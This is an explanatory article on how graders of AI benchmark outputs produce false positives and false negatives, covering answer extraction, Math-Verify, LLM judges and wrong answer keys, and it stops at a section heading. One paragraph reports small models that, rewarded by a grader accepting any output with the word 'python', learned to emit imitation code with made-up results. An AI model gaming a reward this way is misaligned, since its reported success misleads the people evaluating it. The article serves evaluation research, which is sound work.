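# False positives and false negatives in grading AI outputs against reference answers

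## How grading an answer resembles a hypothesis test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. The main result is usually accuracy, the share of the model's outputs marked correct. In most benchmarks, a program marks the outputs. This can be a rule that compares two strings of text, a suite of software tests, or a second language model with marking instructions (an LLM judge). People mark outputs where time and money allow. The word "grader" covers all of these, though papers also use "verifier", "judge" or "autograder".

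A false positive is an incorrect output that the grader marks correct, and a false negative is a correct output that the grader marks incorrect. Both terms come from medical testing and statistics. Statisticians developed a theory of such errors about a century ago, but only part of it applies to grading.

### From question to verdict

A mathematics benchmark might include the question "What is the probability that a fair coin lands heads?" and store the reference answer "1/2", also known as the answer key, gold answer or ground-truth label. The model writes a few lines of working and ends with "the probability is 0.5". A program then looks for the final answer in that text, typically by searching for a set phrase or for a box that the model was told to draw. If it extracts "0.5", it may tidy both strings, for instance by stripping spaces, before comparing them. A program that compares them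 character by character will mark the model's correct answer "incorrect" because "0.5" and "1/2" are different strings. This pair of strings comes from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors.

The answer key was correct in this case, and the error came from the comparison. Metric bias is systematic error that comes from the scoring rule and would remain even if every reference answer were right. Extraction can also cause it. If the program looks for a boxed answer and the model didn't box one, the program compares an empty string with "1/2" and again returns "incorrect".

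Label noise means errors in the reference answers. If the key for the coin question were "1/4", even a perfect comparison would reject every answer of one half and accept every answer of one quarter. A single wrong key can therefore produce both kinds of error, in different models' outputs.

Neither checker errors nor wrong answer keys are rare. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that gave four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers mathematically identical rewrites of the reference answer. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and whitespace and punctuation caused most of one configuration's failures. The audit also found a checker that wrongly accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. The survey also mentions wrong keys in a sample of tasks that involve translating plain-language questions into database queries, where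 62% of the tasks had annotation errors.

Both errors depend on a standard of correctness, which the benchmark's designer has to choose. For most benchmarks, the standard is the final answer alone. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer also wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps becomes a false positive.

### The null hypothesis and the two errors

A hypothesis test is a procedure for using data to choose between two claims. The default claim, called the null hypothesis, is usually that some effect or difference does not exist. In a drug trial, for example, the null hypothesis is that the drug does nothing. The investigator computes a number from the data, called the test statistic, and rejects the null hypothesis when that number would be too unusual if the hypothesis were true.

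A hypothesis test can produce two kinds of error. A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, such as declaring a useless drug effective. A type II error is keeping a null hypothesis that is false, such as missing a drug that works. Before the study, the investigator sets the significance level, α, which is the largest tolerable probability of a type I error. The probability of a type II error is β, and power, 1 − β, is the probability that the test detects a real effect. According to *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, α is conventionally 0.05 and β 0.20, which gives a power of 80%.

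According to *P-values*, a review of the disputes over significance testing, the mathematicians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson introduced the two errors in 1928. In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they doubted that any test based on probability could give valuable evidence about one particular hypothesis. They instead offered a "rule of behaviour" under which "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". Benchmark grading is similar in that readers of a leaderboard care how often the verdicts are right over a thousand questions, and few care about the verdict on any single question.

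In this analogy, the null hypothesis is that the output is incorrect. An output therefore earns no credit by default, and the grader rejects the null by marking it correct. A type I error is a false positive, as defined above, in which the grader marks an incorrect output correct. A type II error is a false negative, in which the grader marks a correct output incorrect. Power corresponds to sensitivity, written q1, the share of correct outputs that the grader marks correct. Specificity, written q0, is the share of incorrect outputs that the grader marks incorrect, so 1 − q0 corresponds to the type I error rate, α.

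Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use the terms this way in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. They study systems that screen a model's responses with a cheap automatic score and use an expensive check, such as human inspection, only some of the time. Their type I error rate is the share of incorrect responses that the system accepts on the cheap score alone. Their type II error rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects on the cheap score alone.

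### Reversing the null swaps the names

Logic does not require this choice of null. Someone building a tool to find mistakes will more naturally start from "this proof is valid" and treat finding a flaw as the positive result. Sun (2026) does this in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, which uses a language model to check research-level proofs one step at a time. The paper lists the errors of simpler methods as "False Negatives (Accepting Invalid Proofs)" and "False Positives (Rejecting Valid Proofs)". Accepting an invalid proof is therefore a false negative for Sun but a false positive for Kiyani and colleagues.

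Two other papers make the same choice as Sun. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests graders that check an AI agent's investment-banking work against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. Its main metric treats "unmet" as the positive class, to measure how well a grader catches failures. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) codes an incorrect response as 1 and a correct one as 0, which also makes an incorrect response the positive class.

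| Source | Positive result | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiyani and colleagues | Response accepted | Incorrect response accepted | Correct response rejected |
| Sun | Flaw found | Valid proof rejected | Invalid proof accepted |
| Dücker and colleagues | Criterion unmet | Met criterion marked unmet | Unmet criterion marked met |
| Feng and colleagues | Response flagged as incorrect | Correct response flagged | Incorrect response passed |

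The "false positive rate" measures leniency in one of these four papers and strictness in the other three, so the rates can't be meaningfully compared without checking each paper's definition. Sensitivity and specificity also swap meanings.

Youden's J, defined as q1 + q0 − 1, is unchanged by the swap because it treats the two errors alike. It equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader whose verdicts carry no information. A grader with a J of 0 can still agree with experts most of the time. In the data of Dücker and colleagues, the human experts judged that the agents met 66.3% of the 2,464 criteria, so a grader that always answers "met" agrees with the experts on that same share. If "met" counts as correct, this grader's q1 is 1 and its q0 is 0, so its J is 0.

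### One thousand answers

Write θ for true accuracy, the share of outputs that really are correct, and p for recorded accuracy, the share that the grader marks correct. An output can end up in p by two routes. It may be correct, which happens with probability θ, and the grader then accepts it with probability q1. Or it may be incorrect, with probability 1 − θ, and the grader accepts it anyway with probability 1 − q0. The two routes exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

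p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, state the formula for LLM judges, but nothing in the derivation depends on the grader being a language model. (With known error rates one can also solve it for θ.)

Now let a model answer 1,000 questions, 800 of them correctly, and let the grader have q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.95.

| | Grader marks correct | Grader marks incorrect | Total |
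|---|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | 720 (true positives) | 80 (false negatives) | 800 |
| Output is incorrect | 10 (false positives) | 190 (true negatives) | 200 |
| Total | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

The grader gave the right verdict on 910 of 1,000 outputs, but it recorded an accuracy of 73% when the true accuracy was 80%. It marked 80 correct outputs as wrong and 10 wrong outputs as correct, and the difference between these two counts, 70 outputs, accounts for the seven-point gap.

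Regrouping the terms gives p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, so recorded accuracy is a linear function of true accuracy with slope J. A model that gets nothing right still scores 1 − q0, and a perfect model scores only q1. This grader has J = 0.85, so an improvement of ten points in true accuracy appears as 8.5 points on the leaderboard. The loss can be much larger. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while an LLM judge produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. If these figures follow the survey's definitions, in which false positives are a share of incorrect responses and false negatives a share of correct ones, J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the judge, so the judge would halve every real difference between models. At J = 0 all models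 get the same expected score, and when J is negative the better model has the lower expected score.

### Ten errors, several percentages

The grader in the table produced ten false positives, which is 5% of the 200 incorrect outputs, 1.4% of the 730 accepted outputs, and 1% of all 1,000 outputs. All three percentages are accurate, and each has appeared somewhere under the label "false positives".

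The 5% is the false positive rate in the strict sense, 1 − q0. The 1.4% is the share of accepted outputs that are incorrect, or 1 − precision. Only the 5% describes the grader independently of the model being graded. If the same grader marks 1,000 outputs from a weak model, of which 200 are correct, it accepts 180 of the correct outputs and 40 of the 800 incorrect ones. The false positive rate is still 5%, but false positives now make up 18% of accepted outputs and 4% of all outputs. Precision measured on a strong model is therefore a poor guide to precision on a weak one.

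The same confusion arises with false negatives. The 80 in the table are 10% of the correct outputs, 8% of all outputs and almost 30% of the rejected ones. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% turned out to be correct. That percentage is a share of rejected responses, so the false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejected, could be far lower.

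*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, uses another denominator, the total number of errors. It reports that for its three best judges roughly 60–65% of errors were false positives, and it interprets this as consistent with a known tendency of LLM judges to accept by default. But this share also depends on how many of the graded answers are wrong. For the grader in the table, 10 of 90 errors are false positives, or 11%. For the same grader and the weak model, 40 of 60 are, or 67%. The grader is no more lenient in the second case, but there are more wrong answers for it to accept. A figure like 60–65% is therefore weak evidence about a judge's leanings unless it is reported with the mix of right and wrong answers.

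### Where the two errors cancel

False positives push the score up and false negatives pull it down, so at some level of true accuracy they balance. The balance requires (1 − q0)(1 − θ) = (1 − q1)θ, and solving for θ gives

θ = (1 − q0)/((1 − q0) + (1 − q1))

For q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.95, this is 0.05/0.15, or one third. Suppose a model answers 900 questions and gets 300 right. The grader rejects 30 of the correct outputs and accepts 30 of the 600 incorrect ones, so it records 300 correct answers, which is the true number, even though 60 of its verdicts are wrong. These errors don't affect the total, but a list of failed questions based on the verdicts would include 30 that the model got right and omit 30 that it got wrong.

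Below the break-even point the recorded score is too high, and above it too low, so a single grader can overstate the scores of the weakest models on a leaderboard and understate those of the strongest. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a more lenient judge, q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, which breaks even at 75%. By the formula, that judge would record 54% for a model whose true accuracy is 40%, and 87% for a model at 95%. As models improve on a benchmark with an unchanged grader, false negatives matter more, because fewer wrong answers remain for the grader to accept by mistake.

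### Where the analogy breaks down

A statistician chooses a hypothesis test's false positive rate, α, in advance, but a matching rule offers no such choice. According to *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models*, a paper from a field where the same problem arises, a hypothesis test consists of a null hypothesis, a test statistic and a preselected significance level, and the null must imply a specific distribution for the statistic. In grading, the null hypothesis is "the output is incorrect", which implies no such distribution because there are endless ways to be wrong, and which of them a model will produce depends on the model. The rule itself has no setting that would make it accept 5% of wrong answers, or 1%, so evaluators have to measure its false positive rate against trusted verdicts. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international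 network of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

A grader that outputs a score can come closer to a real test because the score allows an adjustable threshold, which a character-by-character comparison lacks. The algorithm of Kiyani and colleagues lets the user set targets α and β for the two error rates. It accepts responses above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to the expensive check. It also occasionally sends a response from the accept or reject region to look for errors, and adjusts the thresholds according to the results. Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates stay under their targets, up to some slack for finite samples, without assumptions about the model or the quality of the score. The guarantee requires paying for the expensive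 checks.

The more serious difference concerns bias. *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors*, an introduction for medical researchers, sets out the four possible outcomes of a test "assuming that the study is free of bias", a condition graders rarely meet. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random from systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. A random error occurs with a fixed probability that depends only on whether the output is truly correct. A systematic error depends on the question and the output, for example on whether the output contains a certain keyword or layout. The rejection of "0.5" is systematic because the same rule will reject it every time. Errors caused by a particular language's number formats are also systematic, so *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) computes false negative and false positive rates separately for each language,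 against a trusted comparison that first converts digits, percentages and signs to a common form.

Grading errors, even random ones, don't average out over a large benchmark. More questions shrink the sampling error, which is the uncertainty from having drawn these questions and not others, but they don't change the gap between p and θ. With 1,000 independent questions, a recorded accuracy of 73% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 70.2% to 75.8%, which excludes the true accuracy of 80%. With 100,000 questions, the interval narrows to between 72.7% and 73.3% but is still centered on the wrong value.

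When a grader's errors are systematic, q1 and q0 are no longer constants of the grader but vary with the question and with the habits of the model that answers. Egashira and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic, with the grader's verdict as the reward. Random errors, at a false positive rate of 20% or a false negative rate of 50%, delayed learning but changed the final result little. A grader that wrongly accepted any output containing the word "python" drove true accuracy to nearly zero, because the models learned to write imitation code with made-up results. Benchmark scoring lacks that feedback loop, unless developers tune their models to the benchmark. But in both settings, a single average error rate doesn't show how errors vary with the question and the model.

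### Errors about outputs and errors about models

The evaluation literature also uses "type I error" when comparing whole models. The null hypothesis is that the two models are equally good, and a type I error is concluding that one is better when they are equal. The standard tool is the z-score, the difference between the two scores divided by the standard error of that difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives 1.96 as the conventional cut-off, which corresponds to α = 0.05.

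Making many comparisons at once makes false positives more likely. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs. In 19% of the runs, at least one pair looked significantly different. A Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%. The same mistake can occur with real leaderboards. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction.

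Feng and colleagues' procedure accounts for errors both in judging single outputs and in deciding whether to certify a model. They want to certify that a model's failure rate is below some limit, so their null hypothesis is that the rate is at or above it, and a type I error is certifying an unreliable model. The procedure also takes into account the judge's errors on single outputs, because these change the failure rate the judge would record for a model at the limit. Suppose the limit is 25% and the judge is the grader with q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.95. That grader flags 95% of incorrect answers and 10% of correct ones, so a model exactly at the limit would have an expected recorded failure rate of 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.25, or about 31%. The recorded rate should therefore be compared with 31% rather than 25%.

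An ordinary significance test makes no such adjustment. It treats the verdicts as correct and accounts only for chance in the choice of questions and in the model's sampling. If the grader has the same q1 and q0 for both models, the recorded gap is J times the true gap, so the models stay in the right order as long as J is positive. But if the error rates differ between models, the test can find a significant gap where none exists. Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 80%, and one writes its answers as fractions, like the answer key, while the other uses decimals. The grader accepts 99% of the first model's correct answers and 90% of the second's, and it accepts 5% of wrong answers from either. The recorded scores are 80.2% and 73%. On 1,000 questions that gap has a z-score of about 3.8, far beyond the cut-off, although the models differ only in how they write their answers.

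## A mathematics leaderboard that rejected correct answers

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable AI models, scored many models too low because of how they wrote their answers. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes the fault and how the company, which ran the leaderboard, fixed it.

The fault was in MATH-Hard, a task with 1,324 problems at high-school and university level. These are the problems rated most difficult in MATH, a widely used dataset, and they cover seven topics, including algebra and number theory. The reference answers are short. Many are numbers, but some are equations, intervals, sets or matrices.

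### Three points of failure

The prompt showed the model five solved examples, and the model had to end its solution with the words "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A program then extracted the text in place of [ANSWER], parsed it into a mathematical expression using SymPy, a software library for algebra, and compared the expression with the reference answer. A correct answer could fail at any of these steps.

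The program extracted answers only from the prescribed sentence. When one model instead ended by stating that the sum of an infinite geometric series was 7/9, the program extracted nothing and marked the answer wrong. It also missed boxed answers, which many models write with the \boxed{} command in LaTeX, the markup language mathematicians use for formulas.

Parsing could fail even when a model wrote its answer in the required sentence. When one model gave the answer 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 this way, the program parsed it as the number 0. It extracted no expression from "100%", a matrix or a union of two intervals.

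Some answers passed extraction and parsing but failed at the comparison. The program treated "k = 1" and "1" as different because it had no rule for dropping the "k =". It also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, which is easier to defend because the two numbers aren't equal. A grader that accepts the decimal needs a rule for how much rounding to allow.

An answer gets credit only if it passes all three steps, so the pass rates multiply. If each step loses 5% of the correct answers that reach it, the grader's sensitivity is 0.95³, or about 0.86, and it rejects about one correct answer in seven.

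### Regrading 3,751 models

Hugging Face replaced the program with Math-Verify, its own grader, which recognises more ways of introducing an answer and more kinds of notation. In February 2025 the company published new results for all 3,751 models submitted to the leaderboard. On average, a model got credit for 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 percentage points. The largest average gains were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), probably because answers in those topics are often sets or matrices. In extreme cases a model gained almost 90 points on one of these topics, so the old program must have rejected at least about nine in ten of the model's correct answers there.

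The gains were very uneven. Scores more than doubled for the Qwen models, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba, and almost tripled for the models of DeepSeek, another Chinese company. These ratios give a rough estimate of the old program's sensitivity. If a grader never accepts a wrong answer, recorded accuracy is sensitivity times true accuracy, or q1·θ. Regrading did not change θ, so the ratio of the two scores is the ratio of the two graders' sensitivities. If Math-Verify accepted every correct answer, the old program's sensitivity was below 0.5 for Qwen models and a little over a third for DeepSeek models. If Math-Verify missed some, the old program's sensitivity was even lower.

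The order of the models changed too. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, and models derived from Qwen took nearly all the places just below them. On the overall leaderboard, which combines mathematics with other tasks, the top four models kept their places, but many others rose by 200 places or more.

The regrading compared one program's grades with another's, without human verdicts on the answers. The 4.66 points are therefore a net change in score and do not measure how many errors Math-Verify itself makes.

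### Why some model families lost more than others

DeepSeek's models typically put the final answer in a box, and the old grading program couldn't read boxed answers. A model trained on many solutions that end the same way tends to keep that ending even when the prompt asks for another. Models from the same developer, or derived from the same parent model, therefore lost points for the same reason.

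A later experiment, reported in *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), shows how large the effect can be. The paper compares three ways of grading the same outputs from Qwen3-8B, a small model that attempted each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 eight times. The prompt asked for a last line beginning with "Answer:", but the model had been trained to box its answers and often gave only the boxed answer, without the requested line.

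| Where the grader looks for the answer | How it compares | Recorded accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line only | As strings, after tidying | 18.55% |
| "Answer:" line, otherwise the box | As strings, after tidying | 78.15% |
| Math-Verify's default search | As algebra | 96.35% |

Extracting the boxed answer added 59.6 points. Switching to Math-Verify's algebraic comparison added another 18.2, because it accepted equivalent forms such as 0.5 for 1/2 or 2√2 for √8. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a competition whose answers are all whole numbers, the switch added only 2.5 points, because there are fewer ways to write a whole number.

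Further training can change a model's format, which can change the grader's sensitivity. The same post reports scores for Qwen3-8B before and after 100 steps of training meant to shorten its solutions. The trained model used plainer notation and wrote the "Answer:" line more often. The strictest grader's score rose from 18.55% to 84.97%, while the score from Math-Verify fell from 96.35% to 93.00%. Most of that fall was also an artefact, because some of the new "Answer:" lines contained words, or fractions without LaTeX markup, which Math-Verify's default search doesn't pick up. A second pass that looked for them recovered 3.23 points. For the larger Qwen3-14B, the second pass recovered 5.47 points and turned an apparent loss of 3.5 points into a gain of at least 1.2.

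*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* recommends applying one fixed grader to a model before and after training. That is sensible but not enough, because the strictest grader was the same program both times and still recorded a gain of 66 points for a model whose mathematics had hardly changed.

### Precision and recall of three rule-based graders

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared graders' verdicts with trusted ones. They collected 8,000 responses from Qwen and DeepSeek models to problems from four mathematics training datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each response as matching the reference answer or not. Two people then labelled a sample of 1,000 responses, including some to science questions. Their agreement with GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both GPT-4o and the people judged against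 the reference answer, so the study can't detect wrong reference answers.

They tested three rule-based graders. One mainly matches strings. The other two, Math-Verify and a grader from the Qwen team, interpret LaTeX, can recognise many equivalent expressions, and performed similarly.

Huang and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, also called sensitivity. On responses from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, all three graders had a precision above 99%. Recall averaged 86%, so the graders rejected an average of 14% of correct responses. On Skywork-OR1, a dataset of challenging problems, recall was as low as 78%. On a separate set of general science questions, Math-Verify's recall was 47%, so it rejected more than half of the correct answers.

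The precision figure is slightly less reassuring than it looks, because precision also depends on the share of responses that are correct. Suppose a grader with 86% recall and 99% precision marks 1,000 responses. If 500 are correct, it accepts 430 of those and about 4 of the 500 incorrect ones, a false positive rate of under 1%. If 900 are correct, it accepts 774 of those and about 8 of the 100 incorrect ones, a false positive rate of about 8%.

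Recall also fell as the models got better. With Math-Verify as the grader, recall averaged 0.92 for the DeepSeek models that reason at length before answering and was clearly higher for weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that the rules misjudge answers to the complex problems, which only the advanced models solve.

This can happen even if the grader treats each problem the same way for every model. Suppose a benchmark has 500 problems with simple answers and 500 with complicated ones. The grader accepts 98% of correct simple answers, 70% of correct complicated answers and no wrong answers. A weak model solves 400 of the simple problems and 50 of the complicated ones. It gets credit for 427 of its 450 correct answers, a recall of 95%. A strong model solves 490 of the simple problems and 400 of the complicated ones, and gets credit for 760 of its 890 correct answers, a recall of 85%.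 The true gap between the models is 44 percentage points, but the leaderboard shows 33.

### Testing graders on rewritten answer keys

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) reports the audit of rewritten reference answers mentioned in the previous section. The method needs no labelled responses. Some rewrites, such as adding a full stop, changing the spacing or leaving a fraction unreduced, keep the mathematical meaning, so any rejection is certain to be a false negative. Others, such as adding one to a number, change the meaning, so any acceptance is certain to be a false positive. With 43 kinds of rewrite and 4,990 reference answers, the audit produced 307,420 verdicts from the four configurations.

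| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String matching after tidying | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation |
| Cascade: string, then number, then algebra | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions it couldn't parse |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX settings | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation |

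The bottom two rows show two configurations of Math-Verify, the software used to repair the leaderboard. With the default settings, 93% of its failures came from whitespace and punctuation, typically a full stop or a line break after the answer. By the audit's counts, it would have accepted about 98.6% of the rewrites if it had handled those correctly. The two configurations gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs, so a paper that names Math-Verify as its grader without giving the settings doesn't tell readers enough about how answers were graded.

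The cascade, by contrast, never gave a wrong verdict on an equivalent rewrite, but it gave no verdict on 12.7% of them because it crashed, timed out or couldn't parse the text. A benchmark that counts a missing verdict as "incorrect" turns each of these into a false negative.

These acceptance rates aren't estimates of sensitivity on a real benchmark, because models don't produce the 43 kinds of rewrite equally often, and Xin makes no claim about the effect on any model's score. The four rates also aren't strictly comparable, because Xin scored each configuration only on the answer forms it is meant to handle. Results depend heavily on the mix of inputs. In this audit, a string matcher accepted more rewrites than Math-Verify did, but on the Qwen3-8B outputs, a similar string matcher gave a score 18 points lower than Math-Verify did, because that model varied its algebra more than its punctuation.

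The off-by-one errors that the audit found come from the cascade's numerical step. To allow for rounding, this step accepts an answer a when its distance from the reference r is small relative to r:

|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|

This sensibly accepts 0.33333 for a reference of 1/3. The permitted difference is 0.9999 for a reference of 9,999, so the grader rejects 10,000, but it is exactly 1 for a reference of 10,000, so the grader accepts 10,001. For a reference of one million, it would accept anything within 100 of the right answer.

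Xin tried 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 with a reference below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a reference of 10,000 or more. The 16% false positive rate is therefore just the share of the test with large references. The rule would do the most harm on counting problems, where answers are often large whole numbers and off-by-one errors are easy to make. Requiring an exact match whenever the reference is a whole number would remove the problem.

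### A rule and an LLM judge on MATH-500

An LLM judge can recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same answer without anyone writing a rule for it, but it may also accept wrong answers that a rule would never accept. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats rejecting correct answers as the typical failure of rule-based graders and accepting wrong ones as the typical failure of LLM judges. Its examples are a rule-based checker that rejects 12/36 when the reference is 1/3, and a judge that accepts a wrong solution because of superficial cues, or even a single misleading token (a word or part of a word).

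The MATH-500 error rates that the previous section took from Gupta and Joshi come from this study. Interpreted as before, those rates give q1 = 0.896 and q0 = 1 for the rule, and q1 = 0.838 and q0 = 0.664 for the judge.

Suppose a strong model answers 400 of the 500 problems correctly. The judge rejects about 65 of those answers and accepts about 34 of the 100 wrong ones, so it marks 369 correct, or 73.8%. If a weak model answers 150 correctly, the judge rejects 24 of those but accepts 118 of the 350 wrong answers, so it marks 243 correct, or 48.7%.

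| | Strong model | Weak model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80.0% | 30.0% | 50.0 points |
| Recorded by the rule | 71.7% | 26.9% | 44.8 points |
| Recorded by the judge | 73.8% | 48.7% | 25.1 points |

The same judge lowers the strong model's score by 6 points and raises the weak model's by almost 19. Its errors cancel out at a true accuracy of about 67%, and it inflates every score below that. The rule lowers both scores by the same proportion, so the models can still be compared.

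For the strong model, the judge's score is closer to the true score than the rule's, even though the judge made about 98 wrong verdicts and the rule only 42. Someone who compared the graders only by one strong model's final score would pick the worse grader.

These figures describe one judge, and other judges have erred in other directions. In *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025), people checked 100 verdicts on mathematics answers from each of three judges. Google's Gemma-2-27b and Gemini 1.5 Pro had false positive rates of 15% and 4%, respectively, and no false negatives, while GPT-4o had a false negative rate of 10% and no false positives. All the errors involved units. Gupta and Joshi also cite a model, trained to score mathematics solutions, that accepted 2% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A hundred verdicts per judge is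 a small sample, but the results show that judges are not always lenient.

Newer judges can do far better, at least on easy comparisons. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of mathematics questions, uses GPT-5 as its judge. On 70,431 outputs for questions with whole-number answers, GPT-5 agreed with a rule-based grader 99.31% of the time. GPT-5 was more lenient than the rule-based grader in 351 of the 483 disagreements and stricter in the other 132.

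*KCSAT-ML* concludes that the judge has no systematic tendency to accept or reject. The counts don't quite support that, since lenient disagreements were almost three times as common as strict ones, though both were rare. The choice of outputs is a larger limitation, because the comparison leaves out another 24,641 outputs in which the rules found no final answer and covers only whole numbers, which are the easiest answers to compare. The 99.31% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge handles fractions, formulas or olympiad problems, where judging is harder.

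*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose language models with models trained specifically to check answers, using expert labels on responses to about 4,000 advanced questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The specialised graders were more accurate, at up to 96.48% in chemistry, but tended to reject correct answers in unfamiliar forms. The general models accepted a wider range of correct answers but were also more likely to accept wrong ones.

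A benchmark can also combine the two kinds of grader. Huang and colleagues applied a rule first, then used a small language model to regrade only the responses that the rule had rejected. This raised recall by about 3 points over the rule alone and kept precision above 98%. The second step can't add false negatives, because it leaves the rule's acceptances unchanged, but it can add false positives, and how many depends on the model. When the researchers submitted meaningless symbols, such as a lone bracket, as the answer, one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model accepted them 29.7% of the time, and a general model with 72 billion parameters accepted them 0.4% of the time.

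### Whether a badly formatted answer is wrong

Hugging Face wrote that the extraction failures matter if the question is "how good the model is at math". Someone testing whether a model follows instructions could reasonably fail an answer that ignores the requested ending. Under that standard, the old leaderboard was right to give no credit for "7/9" in the wrong sentence, and the rejection is a true negative.

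The strict standard has some merit. Software that reads a model's output often needs a fixed format, and the MATH-Hard prompt showed the required sentence five times. A grader that instead searches the whole response may mistake an intermediate result for the final answer or give credit to a model that offers several answers.

But the task was called MATH-Hard, and readers took its scores as a measure of mathematical ability. Format is also much easier to change than ability. Qwen3-8B went from 18.55% to 84.97% on the strictest grader after training meant only to shorten its solutions. When a benchmark combines formatting and mathematical ability in one number, readers can't tell which of them a low score reflects.

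The argument about instructions applies only to the extraction failures. The model that answered 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 had written the required sentence, and the program still misread it. For Qwen3-8B, up to 59.6 points of the 77.8-point gap between the strictest grader and Math-Verify could count as a penalty for ignoring the prompt. That leaves at least 18.2 points, because the prompt required an "Answer:" line but included no instruction to write 1/2 rather than 0.5.

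Some math questions require the answer in a particular form. One example in *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* pairs the reference answer (x − 1)² with the response x² − 2x + 1. Math-Verify accepts the response because the two expressions are equal for every x. That is correct if the question was "What is the square of x − 1?", but it is a false positive if the question was "Factor x² − 2x + 1", because the response only repeats the expression in the question. A grader that is given only the two answers can't tell these cases apart.

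Li and colleagues gave the *VerifyBench* annotators written guidelines for such decisions. Annotators had to accept differences in spelling, punctuation and notation, and to treat "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer. They had to mark a response wrong if it derived the right result but then stated a different final answer. An automatic grader needs equally explicit rules, and these should be published with its scores. Xin recommends reporting the grader's version, extraction settings and coverage, which is the share of inputs on which it returned a verdict.

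## Wrong answer keys, from ImageNet to FrontierMath

Better extraction and comparison can't help when the reference answer is wrong. With a wrong key, such as "1/4" for the coin question, an exact comparison rejects correct outputs and accepts only those that repeat the mistake. An LLM judge told to trust the reference answer makes the same errors.

### The arithmetic of a wrong key

Suppose each question has K options, one of them right, and let e be the share of questions with a wrong key. Assume the errors are random, meaning that the model picks the right option equally often whether the key is right or wrong, and that when the model and the key are both wrong, they match with probability 1/(K − 1).

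A correct output gets credit only if the key is right, which happens with probability θ(1 − e). An incorrect output gets credit only if the key is wrong in the same way, which happens with probability (1 − θ)·e/(K − 1). Recorded accuracy is the sum:

p = θ(1 − e) + (1 − θ)·e/(K − 1)

For θ = 0.95, e = 0.065 and K = 4, the two terms are 0.888 and 0.001, so the model scores about 88.9%. On 1,000 questions, it loses credit for 62 of its 950 correct answers and gets credit for about one of its 50 incorrect ones.

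Sensitivity here is 1 − e, or 0.935, and specificity is 1 − e/(K − 1), or 0.978. J, their sum minus 1, is therefore 0.913, so a ten-point gap between two models shrinks to about nine. The two kinds of error cancel when true accuracy is 1/K, the accuracy of random guessing. Guessing on four-option questions therefore has an expected score of 25% however many answers in the key are wrong. Every model that beats chance scores below its true accuracy, and a perfect model scores 93.5%.

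When answers are open-ended, accidental matches are rare. If the right answer is 48,611 and the key has 48,612, a model that makes a different mistake will almost never answer 48,612. The second term is effectively zero, so p = θ(1 − e). This barely affects the 95% model, which still scores 88.8%. A model with a true accuracy of 30% would score 29.6% with four options and 28.1% with open-ended answers.

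### Models that repeat the key's mistakes

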